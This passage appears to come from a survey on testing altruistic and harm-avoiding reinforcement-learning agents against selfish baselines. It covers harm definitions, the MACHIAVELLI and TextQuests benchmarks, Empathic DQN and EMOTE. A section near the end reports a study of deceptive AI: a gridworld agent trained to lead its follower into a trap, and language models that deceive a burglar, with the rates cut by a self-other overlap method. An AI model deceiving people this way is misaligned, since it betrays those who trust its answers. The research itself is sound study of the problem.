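The table contains two of the comparisons from the warehouse. For the next agent, zero means that nobody has used the kitchen, so each entry shows that agent's gain or loss relative to a world without the first agent. Reading down a column shows how the considerate agent differs from the selfish baseline.

Salad distinguishes the considerate agent from the selfish baseline, but not from an agent that plans for its own future. The two cooks have the same abilities, so a closed fridge is equally useful to both. An agent that expected to cook again would therefore close it for its own sake.

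The two methods give different results in Peanut and Salt because the next agent differs from the first. In Peanut, the agent that plans for itself has no allergy, so it cleans the kitchen without disinfecting it, and the next agent cannot cook. In Salt, it puts the shaker on the top shelf, which it can reach easily but the shorter next agent needs an extra step to reach. The next agent is better off than under the selfish baseline, which leaves it unable to finish, but worse off than in an unused kitchen. The considerate agent also uses one step on the salt, so it avoids this harm without taking any extra steps.

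In Cookies, the selfish agent does the next one no harm. Its entry is 0, 0, which means that the next agent finds the kitchen as good as it was at the start. The −2 therefore measures help: the considerate agent spends one step turning the oven on and saves the next agent two, which is worthwhile for any w above 0.5. With the third version of F, the agent would leave the oven off, because improving on the starting state would earn it nothing. Researchers who claim that a design avoids harm should not count cases like this one as harm avoided.

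These scenarios are small, and each is built to bring out one difference. The first agent knows exactly what the next one can expect from every state, so the scenarios show what the objective favours when the designer can supply that information. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong information could lead the agent to fail others or even harm them.

### When more caring makes things worse

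Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested how behaviour changes with w in Craft-World, a gridworld modelled on Minecraft. Agents fetch tools and materials and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory is locked, and there is only one key. The first agent learned with a fixed α₁ and various values of α₂, and the second followed a purely self-interested policy.

At α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key and the second could not make its box. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and greatly increased the second agent's. As α₂ rose further, the first agent began to carry extra materials to the factory for the second. This work lowered the first agent's reward by more than it raised the second's, so their average reward fell.

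Leaving discounting aside, an agent that maximises its own reward + w × the other agent's reward maximises the total when w = 1. When w = 3, it will give up 2 units of its own reward to give the other agent 1, because −2 + 3 × 1 = +1, even though the total falls by 1. An experimenter who looked only at the other agent's reward would see it improve steadily and miss the fall in the total.

A high weight on one agent can also hurt a third. In another test, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gives the owner no weight walks through, and one with a weight of 1 goes around. An agent with a weight of 10 gives up 50 points to build a fence. The fence keeps out one later walker, which spares the owner only 20 points and makes the walker take a longer route.

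### Defining harm

Whether the considerate warehouse robot "harms" the worker depends on what the definition of harm compares. Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula by choosing a default action:

harm = average of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)

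benefit = average of max(0, actual outcome − outcome under the default)

They prove that the difference between the average outcomes of the action and the default is benefit minus harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, 30 percentage points more than with no treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it.

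Averages from experiments with agents can hide the same thing. If the worker gets 8 units a day on average with the considerate robot and 10 without it, the worker might lose 2 units every day, or lose 5 on half the days and gain 1 on the others. The average change is −2 either way, but the average harm, which counts only the losses, is 2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

The choice of default also affects how an agent behaves if harm is part of its objective. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that penalises variation in the return never makes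 the trade, however strong the penalty, and may cancel the investment instead. It does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm relative to the default does, and it never lowers Alice's expected return.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action, because an agent that takes the default action then does no harm by definition. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did not harm the patient, which seems wrong. The same objection applies to using a selfish agent as the default. A selfish agent is a sound baseline for measuring what concern for others adds, but a poor one for deciding who has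 been harmed, because the selfish warehouse robot's harm relative to itself is zero even though it causes the worker to lose 6 units.

Beckers and colleagues instead use a default *utility*, the level of well-being a person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes a worse outcome than an available alternative would have. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he isn't harmed, because he had no reason to expect the clubs. If a customer leaves no tip, whether that counts as harm depends on whether tips are customary in that country. In the warehouse, the considerate robot harms the worker if the default is 10, since standing idle would have left the worker with 9. If everyone has got used to selfish robots and the default is 4, the considerate robot does no harm.

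They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows what people disagree about. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and Bob, the car's driver, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less than the crash would have. The manufacturer compares steering into the fence with doing nothing, and concludes that the car prevented something worse. Bob compares it with being alerted, and believes he could then have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to consider, though they agree about what happened.

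Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes blames harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models. They apply their own definition to a model of drug doses, measuring harm against a dose of zero. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the expected improvement by only 2%.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the default-action approach to sequences of decisions. It subtracts β × harm rate from the reward, where the harm rate is the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication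 gives 29 and halves the average harm rate to 0.25. The second operation adds 0.25 to the average patient's outcome and has a harm rate of 0.5, so medication is the better second treatment once β exceeds 0.5.

A patient receives only one of the two treatments, so no dataset contains both outcomes for the same person. Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly the two outcomes are correlated, and recommend checking whether the conclusions hold under other assumptions. Researchers using simulated agents can often avoid this problem by replaying an episode with the same random events and a different agent.

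### The random agent as a zero point

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, consists of 134 text-based games whose choices are labelled for deception, killing, theft and other harms. It measures each agent's number of harmful acts relative to that of an agent that chooses at random, which is set to 100. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several agents on ten of the games. The agents' points are given as percentages of the points available.

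| Agent | Points | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an added penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained on reward, then steered away from harm during play | 15.6 | 100 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 |
| Language model told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 |
| Oracle, which sees the harm labels | 13.1 | 82 |

Compared with the reward-only agent, which is the self-interested baseline, the agent trained with a penalty committed 35% fewer violations and gave up only 2 points. Compared with the random agent, it still appears slightly harmful. If we count only violations above the random agent's level in these same runs, the penalty removed 91% of them, from 62 down to 6.

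A score of 100 still involves harm, since a random player kills and steals whenever it happens to pick those options. A score near 100 can also reflect a lack of skill. The language models, both versions of the small LLaMA 2 7B from 2023, earned about as many points as the random agent, so their low violation counts may show only that they did not get far.

The harm random behaviour does also depends on the environment. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested agents in SafeLife, a gridworld where patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agents had to build their own patterns, and their reward ignored damage to the green cells already there. To measure this damage, the researchers simulated the world for 1,000 steps after the agent finished and compared it with a simulation in which the agent had never existed.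 A score of 0 means no damage, and 1 means every green cell was destroyed.

In SafeLife, the random agent did far more harm (a score of 0.69) than a PPO agent after 30 million training steps (0.24). Training on reward alone therefore reduced harm relative to random play, whereas in MACHIAVELLI it increased harm. This is probably because harmful choices often earn reward in MACHIAVELLI's text games, while in SafeLife an agent that wanders aimlessly disturbs more cells. The least destructive SafeLife agent, a DQN with 5 million training steps, scored 0.23 but completed only 4% of its tasks, compared with 10% for the random agent and 71% for the PPO agent.

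*TextQuests* (2025), a newer benchmark by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, does not use a random agent. Language models play 25 classic text adventures for up to 500 steps each, and their harm score is the total severity of their harmful acts. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues advise dividing this total by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. The totals are easiest to interpret when two models get equally far. Without hints, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both completed about 31% of the games on average, but o3's harm score was 18.7 and Grok 4's was 30.4. The scores do not show how much of o3's harm the stories made unavoidable. To find out, researchers would need a player that gets equally far while avoiding every harmful act it can.

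## The same agent with its concern for others switched off

Two language models that get equally far in a game still differ in size, training data and much else, so a gap between their harm scores can have many causes. Researchers who train small agents from scratch can avoid this problem with a matched baseline, an agent that has the same network, training length, observations and environment as the one being tested but gives no weight to others (w = 0).

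The two agents need the same observations and training because a robot that can't see a cat will hit it by accident, and one that has trained for half as long may hit it out of clumsiness. Wei and colleagues trained their egoistic agents in the same framework and with the same learning rate as their treatment agents, so the main remaining difference was the reward. The method also takes little work, since a researcher only has to change one number and run the program again.

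Identical settings may suit one agent better than the other. At w = 1, the values the network has to predict may be twice as large as at w = 0, so the best learning rate may differ. Researchers can tune each agent separately, or add a control agent whose own reward is rescaled in the same way but which learns nothing about others.

### Empathic DQN

In Empathic DQN, the 2019 method of Bussmann and colleagues, a single number turns the treatment into the baseline. The robot learns two sets of Q-values. Q covers only the robot's own reward, while Q_emp also counts the other agent and determines what the robot does. At each step, the robot goes through the following procedure:

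1. It takes the action with the highest Q_emp, apart from occasional random moves.
2. It observes its reward r and the next state.
3. It updates Q as an ordinary DQN would.
4. It constructs a swapped state, in which it stands where the other agent is and the other agent stands in its place.
5. It looks up the highest Q-value available in the swapped state, which serves as an estimate of the other agent's prospects.
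6. It updates Q_emp towards a weighted average of its own prospects and the other agent's.

The average in the last step is

β × (r + γ × highest Q in the next state) + (1 − β) × γ × highest Q in the swapped state

where β is the selfishness parameter. At β = 1, the second half disappears and Q_emp has the same target as Q, so the robot is an ordinary DQN. The program still constructs the swapped states, but they have no effect on behaviour.

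Suppose a robot can move next to a cat or keep its distance. Moving closer leads to a state worth 60 to the robot, but 20 if the two swapped places, because the robot knows from experience how dangerous the cat's position would be. Keeping its distance leads to a state worth 50 either way. If we leave out discounting and the reward for the step itself, the selfish robot moves closer, since 60 is more than 50. At β = 0.5, moving closer is worth 40, so the robot stays away. The two options are equal at β = 0.75, or w = 1/3.

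Both halves of the formula use Q, the selfish values, so the robot judges each move as if it would act selfishly from the next step on, even though it will keep weighing the other agent's prospects.

### The robot and the cat

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method in a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot sees the 5 × 5 squares around it and earns 1 point for every step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat harms the robot, the episode ends. If the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves the room.

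Over five runs per setting, the more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and also survived longer. The cat is the only danger in the room, so a robot that gets rid of it is safe for the rest of the episode. Harming the cat therefore benefits the robot even though its reward has no term for doing so. The less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

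Part of the baseline's lead in its own reward comes from the harm that concern for others is supposed to prevent, so the lead alone doesn't show that this concern made the robot less competent. The less selfish robots' slower learning also makes the harm figures harder to compare. Those figures are averages per episode, and a robot that the cat disables after 100 steps has had little time to harm the cat. The comparison is therefore most informative late in training, when the less selfish robots survive too.

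The DQN with the hand-written penalty lost 100 points whenever it harmed the cat. It harmed the cat less than the selfish robot did, which confirms that a DQN of this kind can learn to avoid the harm. The empathic robot received no explicit signal that harming cats was bad.

A hand-written penalty has to be larger than what the agent gains by causing the harm. If getting rid of the cat added 200 steps to the robot's expected life, a penalty of 100 would still leave the robot 100 points better off, ignoring discounting.

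### Sharing batteries

In the second test, a robot and a human share a room with nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. The human moves at random. Bussmann and colleagues measure how fairly the two share the rewards:

equality = 2 × the smaller total / the sum of both totals

The score is 1 if both earn the same and 0 if one earns everything. The table shows the score for some ways of dividing all nine batteries.

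| Robot's batteries | Human's batteries | Robot's points | Human's points | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 0.75 |

In the experiment, the robot collected fewer batteries as its selfishness fell. Equality was highest at β = 0.5, where both agents' prospects count equally. The ordinary DQN took more than an equal share of the batteries, and the robot with β = 0.25 took fewer than the human.

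Equality is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent cares. In the table, a robot that takes six batteries gets the same equality score as one that takes three, although the human earns 2.7 points in one case and 4.5 in the other. To tell whether the robot gives weight to the human, an experimenter should also look at the human's points.

The hand-designed comparison agent in this test was a DQN whose reward the researchers multiplied by the current equality score. Its training rewarded equality, which they later measured, so a high score would be weak evidence that it could share fairly by other standards.

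Empathic DQN assumes that others value what the robot values. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would gain nothing from being plugged in. They also let the program construct the swapped state even when the robot could not see the cat. These were proof-of-concept experiments, and researchers were still retesting the method in 2025.

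### Inferring what the other agent wants

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to remove the assumption that both agents have the same goals. Their agent watches another agent, which follows a fixed policy, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out what reward would explain its behaviour. It then trains on a mixture:

β × own reward + (1 − β) × other's inferred reward

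Here β changes with the situation. Let ρ be the other agent's prospects minus the learning agent's own, divided by the largest such gap among the states that the learning agent could have moved to. This gives a number between −1 and 1. The selfishness is then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

where c controls how strongly the agent reacts. Since w = (1 − β)/β, this means that w = e^(−cρ). With c = 2, for example, w falls to 0.14 when the other agent is much better off and rises to 7.4 when it is much worse off. The idea is that the agent should help when help is needed, but should not let a predator eat it because the predator would benefit.

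No value of c makes this agent selfish. At c = 0, w is always 1, and a larger c brings w close to 0 in some situations but makes it very large in others. To get a self-interested baseline, researchers have to remove the other agent's reward and retrain.

The framework contains a set of selfish Q-values, which it needs to calculate ρ. They are not a substitute for the baseline because they are learned from the experience of an agent that acts sympathetically, so they may be unreliable in situations that only a selfish agent would seek out.

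*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) keeps this framework but changes how the agent models the other. Inverse reinforcement learning has many possible answers. For example, an agent that walks from A to B may be attracted to B or repelled by A. EMOTE narrows them down by using the learning agent's own values. A neural network, the Imagination Network, alters the scene that the other agent sees until the learning agent would make the same move as the other agent. If the other agent heads for yellow pellets and the learning agent likes red ones, the network can turn the yellow pellets red. The learning agent's Q-values for the altered scene are then used to estimate the other's.

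In the four main games, the learning agent must collect all its pellets before time runs out. In the two assistive games, either the other agent or one of its pellets is locked behind a door that only the learning agent can open, by stepping on a button. In the two adversarial games, the other agent can harm the learning agent, which ends the game. Stepping on a button temporarily reverses their roles, and the learning agent then earns points for harming the other.

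The following percentages come from the 2024 version of the paper, *EMOTE*, by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues. "Selfish" is an agent that learns from its own reward and has no model of the other agent. "Sympathy" is the 2022 method. The two EMOTE columns show one version that alters the scene square by square and one that alters it as a whole. The oracle uses hand-written rules in place of the Imagination Network.

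| Measure | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole scene | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: opened the door | 44 | 99 | 99 | 83 | 100 |
| Assistive 1: won | 80 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| Assistive 2: opened the door | 9 | 17 | 40 | 38 | 19 |
| Assistive 2: won | 89 | 92 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Adversarial 1: harmed the other | 50 | 45 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Adversarial 1: won | 46 | 26 | 40 | 41 | 34 |
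| Adversarial 2: harmed the other | 29 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Adversarial 2: won | 73 | 31 | 44 | 47 | 33 |

In Assistive 1, the selfish agent opened the door in 44% of games, although it gained nothing by doing so. The scoring in the 2023 version probably explains this. An agent loses 1 point for stepping on the button, but also for any other step that earns nothing, so a selfish agent whose route crosses the button has little reason to walk around it. EMOTE opened the door in 99% of games, 55 percentage points more than the selfish agent. Without this baseline, we might have attributed the full 99% to concern for the other agent.

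The selfish agent also won less often than the treatments in Assistive 1. This is odd, because it trained only on its own reward, and the other agent had a fixed policy and so could not repay a favour. Chance could explain the gap, since Senadeera and colleagues report wide margins of error (±11 points for the selfish agent and ±5 for EMOTE by square). If chance is not the cause, the baseline may not have learned its task as well as it could have.

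In Adversarial 1, EMOTE at least halved the harm, and its win rate fell by only 5 or 6 percentage points. In Adversarial 2, it also cut the harm by more than half, but its win rate dropped from 73% to between 44% and 47%.

### Knowledge and concern

The selfish agent in EMOTE appears neither to model the other agent nor to give weight to the other agent's reward, whereas the agent it is compared with does both. Whether both differences matter depends on how modelling the other agent affects behaviour.

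A further game in the 2024 paper has two other agents, each with its own pellets. The learning agent may step on their pellets to reach its own faster, which leaves them with fewer. It trains on

λ × own reward + (1 − λ) × (inferred rewards of the two others)

where λ is fixed. At λ = 1, the agent could still have a perfect model of the others, but the model would have no way to influence what it does. It would behave like the selfish agent, so the baseline differs from the treatment in only one respect that matters. The selfish agent consumed 2.38 of one agent's pellets and 1.66 of the other's on average. The whole-scene version of EMOTE reduced this to 1.75 and 1.08, with a win rate of 93% compared with 95%.

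The comparison is less clear-cut for the four games in the table, because their β varies and also multiplies the agent's own reward. A pellet worth 10 points counts for 9 when β is 0.9 and for 3 when β is 0.3. This could change the agent's route even if it received nothing for the other agent's gains. The selfish baseline removes both the other agent's reward and this rescaling, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

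Knowledge matters more directly when an agent predicts its partner's next move and plans accordingly, as Dragan's cars do. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated it from concern by adding an intermediate agent. Their agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Each agent maximises

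(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

so w = λ/(1 − λ). (Agents that learn about their partner also value information about it.) The results are averages over 25 seeds, with each agent playing against a copy of itself.

| Agent | λ | Learns a detailed model of its partner | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | no | 0% |
| Prediction only | 0 | yes | 0% |
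| Empathic | 0.6 | yes | 95% |

The first two rows differ only in knowledge, and the last two only in concern. Concern therefore made the difference in this experiment.

However, the payoffs made this result almost inevitable. The agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round defecting always earns a selfish player more, so even a perfect prediction would not have changed the selfish agent's choice. Looking further ahead can change it, as it did for the far-sighted selfish agents described earlier.

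Albarracin and colleagues found a similar effect in agents with some concern for their partner. At λ = 0.3, an agent playing against tit-for-tat cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95% when it looked two ahead. They did not test whether looking further ahead has the same effect on the prediction-only agent.

The value of a good model also depended on how much the agents cared. The next table shows how often two agents with the same λ both cooperated, averaged over 20 seeds.

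| λ | w | Without the detailed model | With the detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Knowledge made no difference in selfish agents (w = 0) and little at w = 1 or above, but it made a large difference in between. An experimenter who tested prediction only in selfish agents would conclude that it was useless.

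The empathic agent also kept cooperating with partners that defected every time, which left it about 5 points a round behind them. Under the formula, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. At λ = 0.6, the agent therefore cooperates in both cases.

### What an oracle adds

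A selfish baseline shows how much an agent has improved, but not how much more it could improve. Comparing the agent with an oracle helps show this, because the oracle is given information that the agent being tested has to work out for itself.

The 2023 version of EMOTE had two oracles. The first swapped the colours of the two agents' pellets, on the assumption that each agent feels the same way about its own pellets. The second also hid the button, since the other agent can't press it. The 2024 version kept only the second.

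In Adversarial 1, the selfish agent harmed the other agent in 50% of games, the whole-scene version of EMOTE in 17% and the oracle in 10%. EMOTE therefore achieved 33 points of the oracle's 40-point improvement, or about 83%. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the button, which reverses which agent is in danger when pressed. EMOTE had to learn this from experience, whereas the oracle had a rule for it.

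The oracle isn't always an upper limit, since in Assistive 2 it opened the door in 19% of games, while EMOTE opened it in about 40%. The altered scenes suggest an explanation. The Imagination Network sometimes turned the button into a pellet, because the button lay in front of the door and the other agent often walked that way to reach its pellet. EMOTE may therefore have scored higher by luck, because it inferred the wrong goal for the other agent and this encouraged the learning agent to step on the button.

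Mohamed and colleagues used a more closely matched oracle in 2026. The agent they test has to estimate the others' rewards, while their "true-reward reference" receives the actual rewards and uses them in the same objective. A gap between the two agents suggests that the estimates are imperfect. The main experiments favour the estimating agent because every agent in them earns reward for the same events. Its model of its own reward might transfer less well to agents with different goals.

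### A helper with nothing to gain

Some agents have no selfish version because their only purpose is to help another agent. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), by Franzmeyer and colleagues, describes a helper that assists another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals. The helper tries to increase the number of states the leader can reach in future, for example by opening a door.

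The helper has no task of its own, so its objective is

0 + w × leader's choices

Setting the caring weight w to 0 leaves the helper without a goal, because every policy is then equally good and training favors no action over another. Every positive w leads to the same best policy, since changing it only multiplies the objective by a positive constant.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the helper with one that acts at random and with having no helper at all. The random helper matters because it may open the door by accident. They also trained an oracle helper directly on the leader's reward, which the real helper never sees. They judged every case by the leader's reward. This is a stricter test than counting the leader's options, since a leader may have many options and still earn little reward.

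These comparisons can show that the helper is useful, but not how much it would give up for the leader, because it has nothing to give up. To measure that, researchers would have to give the helper its own task, as Senadeera and colleagues did with their sympathetic agent.

### Between a deceptive agent and an honest one

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to change how an agent treats others without adding their outcomes to its reward. Their method trains a network to process information about itself and about others in similar ways. This method again has no w to set to 0, so they compared an agent trained this way with a deceptive and a non-deceptive baseline.

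In their game, a blue and a red agent both earn reward for approaching a goal. Only the blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. The red agent follows it, and gets trapped if it reaches the fake landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues trained two blue baselines for 40,000 episodes each:

- The *deceptive* baseline earned reward when the red agent was near the fake landmark. It learned to walk there first, trap its follower and then go to the goal.
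- The *honest* baseline earned reward only for being near the goal. It went straight there, and the red agent followed.

The honest baseline most resembles an ordinary self-interested agent, because it pursues its own task and gains nothing from the red agent's success or failure. The deceptive baseline gains when the red agent fails, so it behaves more like a spiteful agent. In the cat experiment, the self-interested agent showed the problem that the treatment was meant to fix, but here it shows the desired behaviour.

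The treated agent started as a copy of the deceptive baseline and trained for another 10,000 episodes with the same deceptive reward. During this training, the researchers took observations in which the red agent was out of view, inserted a red agent into each, and penalised differences in the network's internal activity between the two versions. A second penalty kept the treated agent's movements close to the baseline's so that it wouldn't lose its other skills.

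Carauleanu and colleagues compared the agents by counting suspicious moves, in which the blue agent headed for the fake landmark while the red agent was near and the goal lay in a different direction. The count depends on the minimum speed and the minimum angle between the two directions that a move needs to qualify, so they repeated it for many thresholds. Over eight seeds, the treated agent's count was closer to the honest baseline's than to the deceptive baseline's.

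The deceptive reward stayed in place, so a change in reward can't explain the improvement. The additional 10,000 episodes may have contributed, and a deceptive agent with the same extra training but no overlap penalty would be a closer comparison. It is also unclear whether the treated agent became more considerate. The penalty encourages the network to react the same way whether or not the red agent is there, and an agent that ignores its follower has no reason to lead it into a trap.

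The same paper tested three language models in a scenario where a burglar, Bob, asks which room contains an expensive object that the model itself wants to steal. Naming the wrong room counted as deception. The baseline was each model before treatment. The treatment made the model's internal activity more similar across paired prompts, one about suggesting a room to itself and the other about suggesting a room to Bob. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers, with the treated figures averaged over five seeds.

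| Model | Before treatment | Asked to be honest | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The models' scores on a general test of ability changed little, so they were still broadly capable. They could also still distinguish their own knowledge from Bob's at least 95% of the time. In a new treasure-hunt story, deception fell from about 100% to 0% in the two larger models but stayed at almost 100% in Mistral, the smallest, so Mistral had not learned to be honest in general.

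## Choosing test situations where selfish and considerate agents should act differently

Even a perfectly matched baseline is useless in a situation where both agents would do the same thing. To find the situations where they differ, suppose that helping costs the agent C and gives another agent B, both in units of reward. Helping then changes the quantity the agent maximises by

wB − C

so an agent with caring weight w helps when wB > C. For the self-interested baseline, w = 0 and the change is −C. It helps only when C is negative, which means that helping happens to pay. The two agents therefore have opposite preferences only when

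0 < C < wB

A test situation with a positive C is a *conflict case*, because the agent gives something up by helping another. This also applies to sparing others from harm, where C is what the agent gives up by not doing the harm and B is the loss the other avoids.

Suppose an agent is about to leave with a key that another agent needs. Returning it takes 1 step and saves the other agent 10 steps. If the agent gives the other agent's steps a weight of w relative to its own, it returns the key when 10w > 1, so any w above 0.1 is enough. If returning the key takes a 12-step detour, w has to be above 1.2.

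| Cost of returning the key | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (the key rack is on a short cut) | returns it | returns it | returns it |
| 0 | indifferent | returns it | returns it |
| 1 | keeps it | returns it | returns it |
| 12 | keeps it | keeps it | returns it |

The 12-step detour is a poor test of consideration because the first agent loses more than the second gains. An agent that counts both equally (w = 1) would keep the key, because the total is then higher by 2.

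Varying the number of steps that helping takes gives an estimate of w. An agent that returns the key when doing so takes 4 steps but not when it takes 6 has a w between 0.4 and 0.6, provided it knows that the key is worth 10 to the other agent. If it doesn't know this, the estimate is wrong, because its choice depends only on the product wB, so an agent that cares a lot but underestimates the benefit acts like one that cares little.

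In terms of the selfishness parameter β of Bussmann and colleagues, where w = (1 − β)/β, the agent helps when

β < B/(B + C)

β has to be below 10/11 (about 0.91) for the 1-step return and below 10/22 (about 0.45) for the 12-step detour. A robot with β = 0.95 would keep the key in both cases and look completely selfish, although it gives the other agent a weight of about 0.05.

### The human in the vat

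Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built six small gridworlds that vary in how much an agent must give up to help. The idea comes from a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can move, stand still or smash, which breaks all the vats on the four neighbouring squares. If it walks into a vat, it is stuck there until the episode ends. In four of the layouts, one of the vats contains a human, who cannot get out without help. The reward does not depend on the human or on damage to the vats.

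Whether a selfish agent rescues the human depends on where the vat is. If walking around the vat takes two extra steps and smashing it takes one, smashing saves the agent 0.01, so C is −0.01 and a selfish agent will free whoever is inside. If the vat is away from the agent's route, smashing it takes at least one extra step and gains the agent nothing, so C is at least 0.01 and a selfish agent leaves the human inside.

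The treatment adds two terms to the reward. To calculate them, the agent learns Q-values for 30 imaginary tasks with random rewards, using its experience of the real environment. The terms compare the value of an action with the value of doing nothing for one step:

side-effect penalty = average of max(0, value of doing nothing − value of the action)

empathy term = average of (value of the action − value of doing nothing), both seen from the human's position

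An agent stuck in a vat can collect very little of any imaginary reward, because it can't go anywhere. Smashing a vat that holds a human puts many more rewards within the human's reach, so the empathy term is positive whatever the human wants. The agent that smashes the vat has learned this only from being stuck in vats itself.

The complete reward is

(task reward − α × side-effect penalty + β × empathy term) / ((α + β)/2)

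where β is now the weight on empathy. Setting both weights to 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the baseline is an agent trained on the task reward alone, which is a plain DQN.

Tong and colleagues trained the agents for 10,000 episodes, used six seeds for their comparisons and measured behaviour over the last 100 episodes. The next table shows how often each agent rescued the human, as a percentage.

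| Layout with a human | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the shortest path | 98.7 | 0.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Vat to the side | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| C-shaped layout | 0.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Rescue needs a longer detour | 3.5 | 0 | 100 | 99.7 |

The percentage of vats still intact at the end shows how much damage each agent did.

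| Layout | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the path, no human | 3.8 | 99.5 | 0.7 | 99.2 |
| Vat on the path, human inside | 1.3 | 99.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Vat to the side, human inside | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C-shaped, no human | 49.9 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 66.6 |
| C-shaped, with a human | 50.2 | 73.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Longer detour, with a human | 97.3 | 100 | 56.1 | 51.9 |

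Testing only the layout with the human's vat on the shortest path would have been misleading. In that layout, the plain DQN rescued the human in 98.7% of episodes and the agent with the full reward did so in 99.8%, so the added reward terms would have seemed almost useless. The plain DQN would also have seemed far more considerate than the agent with the side-effect penalty, which left the human in the vat almost every time.

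The other layouts show that the plain DQN smashed the vat because it was taking a short cut. It also smashed the vat when nobody was inside, and it rescued nobody when the vat stood to the side. The agent with the full reward left the empty vat alone. When the vat stood to the side, it made the detour to the human in 99.8% of episodes, so the effect of the added terms in that layout was 99.8 percentage points instead of 1.1.

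The empathy term alone was enough for the rescues, but not for sparing empty vats, because there was nobody whose position the agent could consider. The full reward prevented this damage when a single vat stood in the way, but in the C-shaped layout without a human, the agent still broke a third of the vats. In the layout with the longer detour, smashing from the nearest square would also have broken an empty vat, so the agent walked further and smashed from another side.

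Changing the weights between 1 and 20 made little difference, except when both were 1. The penalty could then be too small to outweigh the steps saved, so the agent sometimes smashed empty vats to reach the goal sooner.

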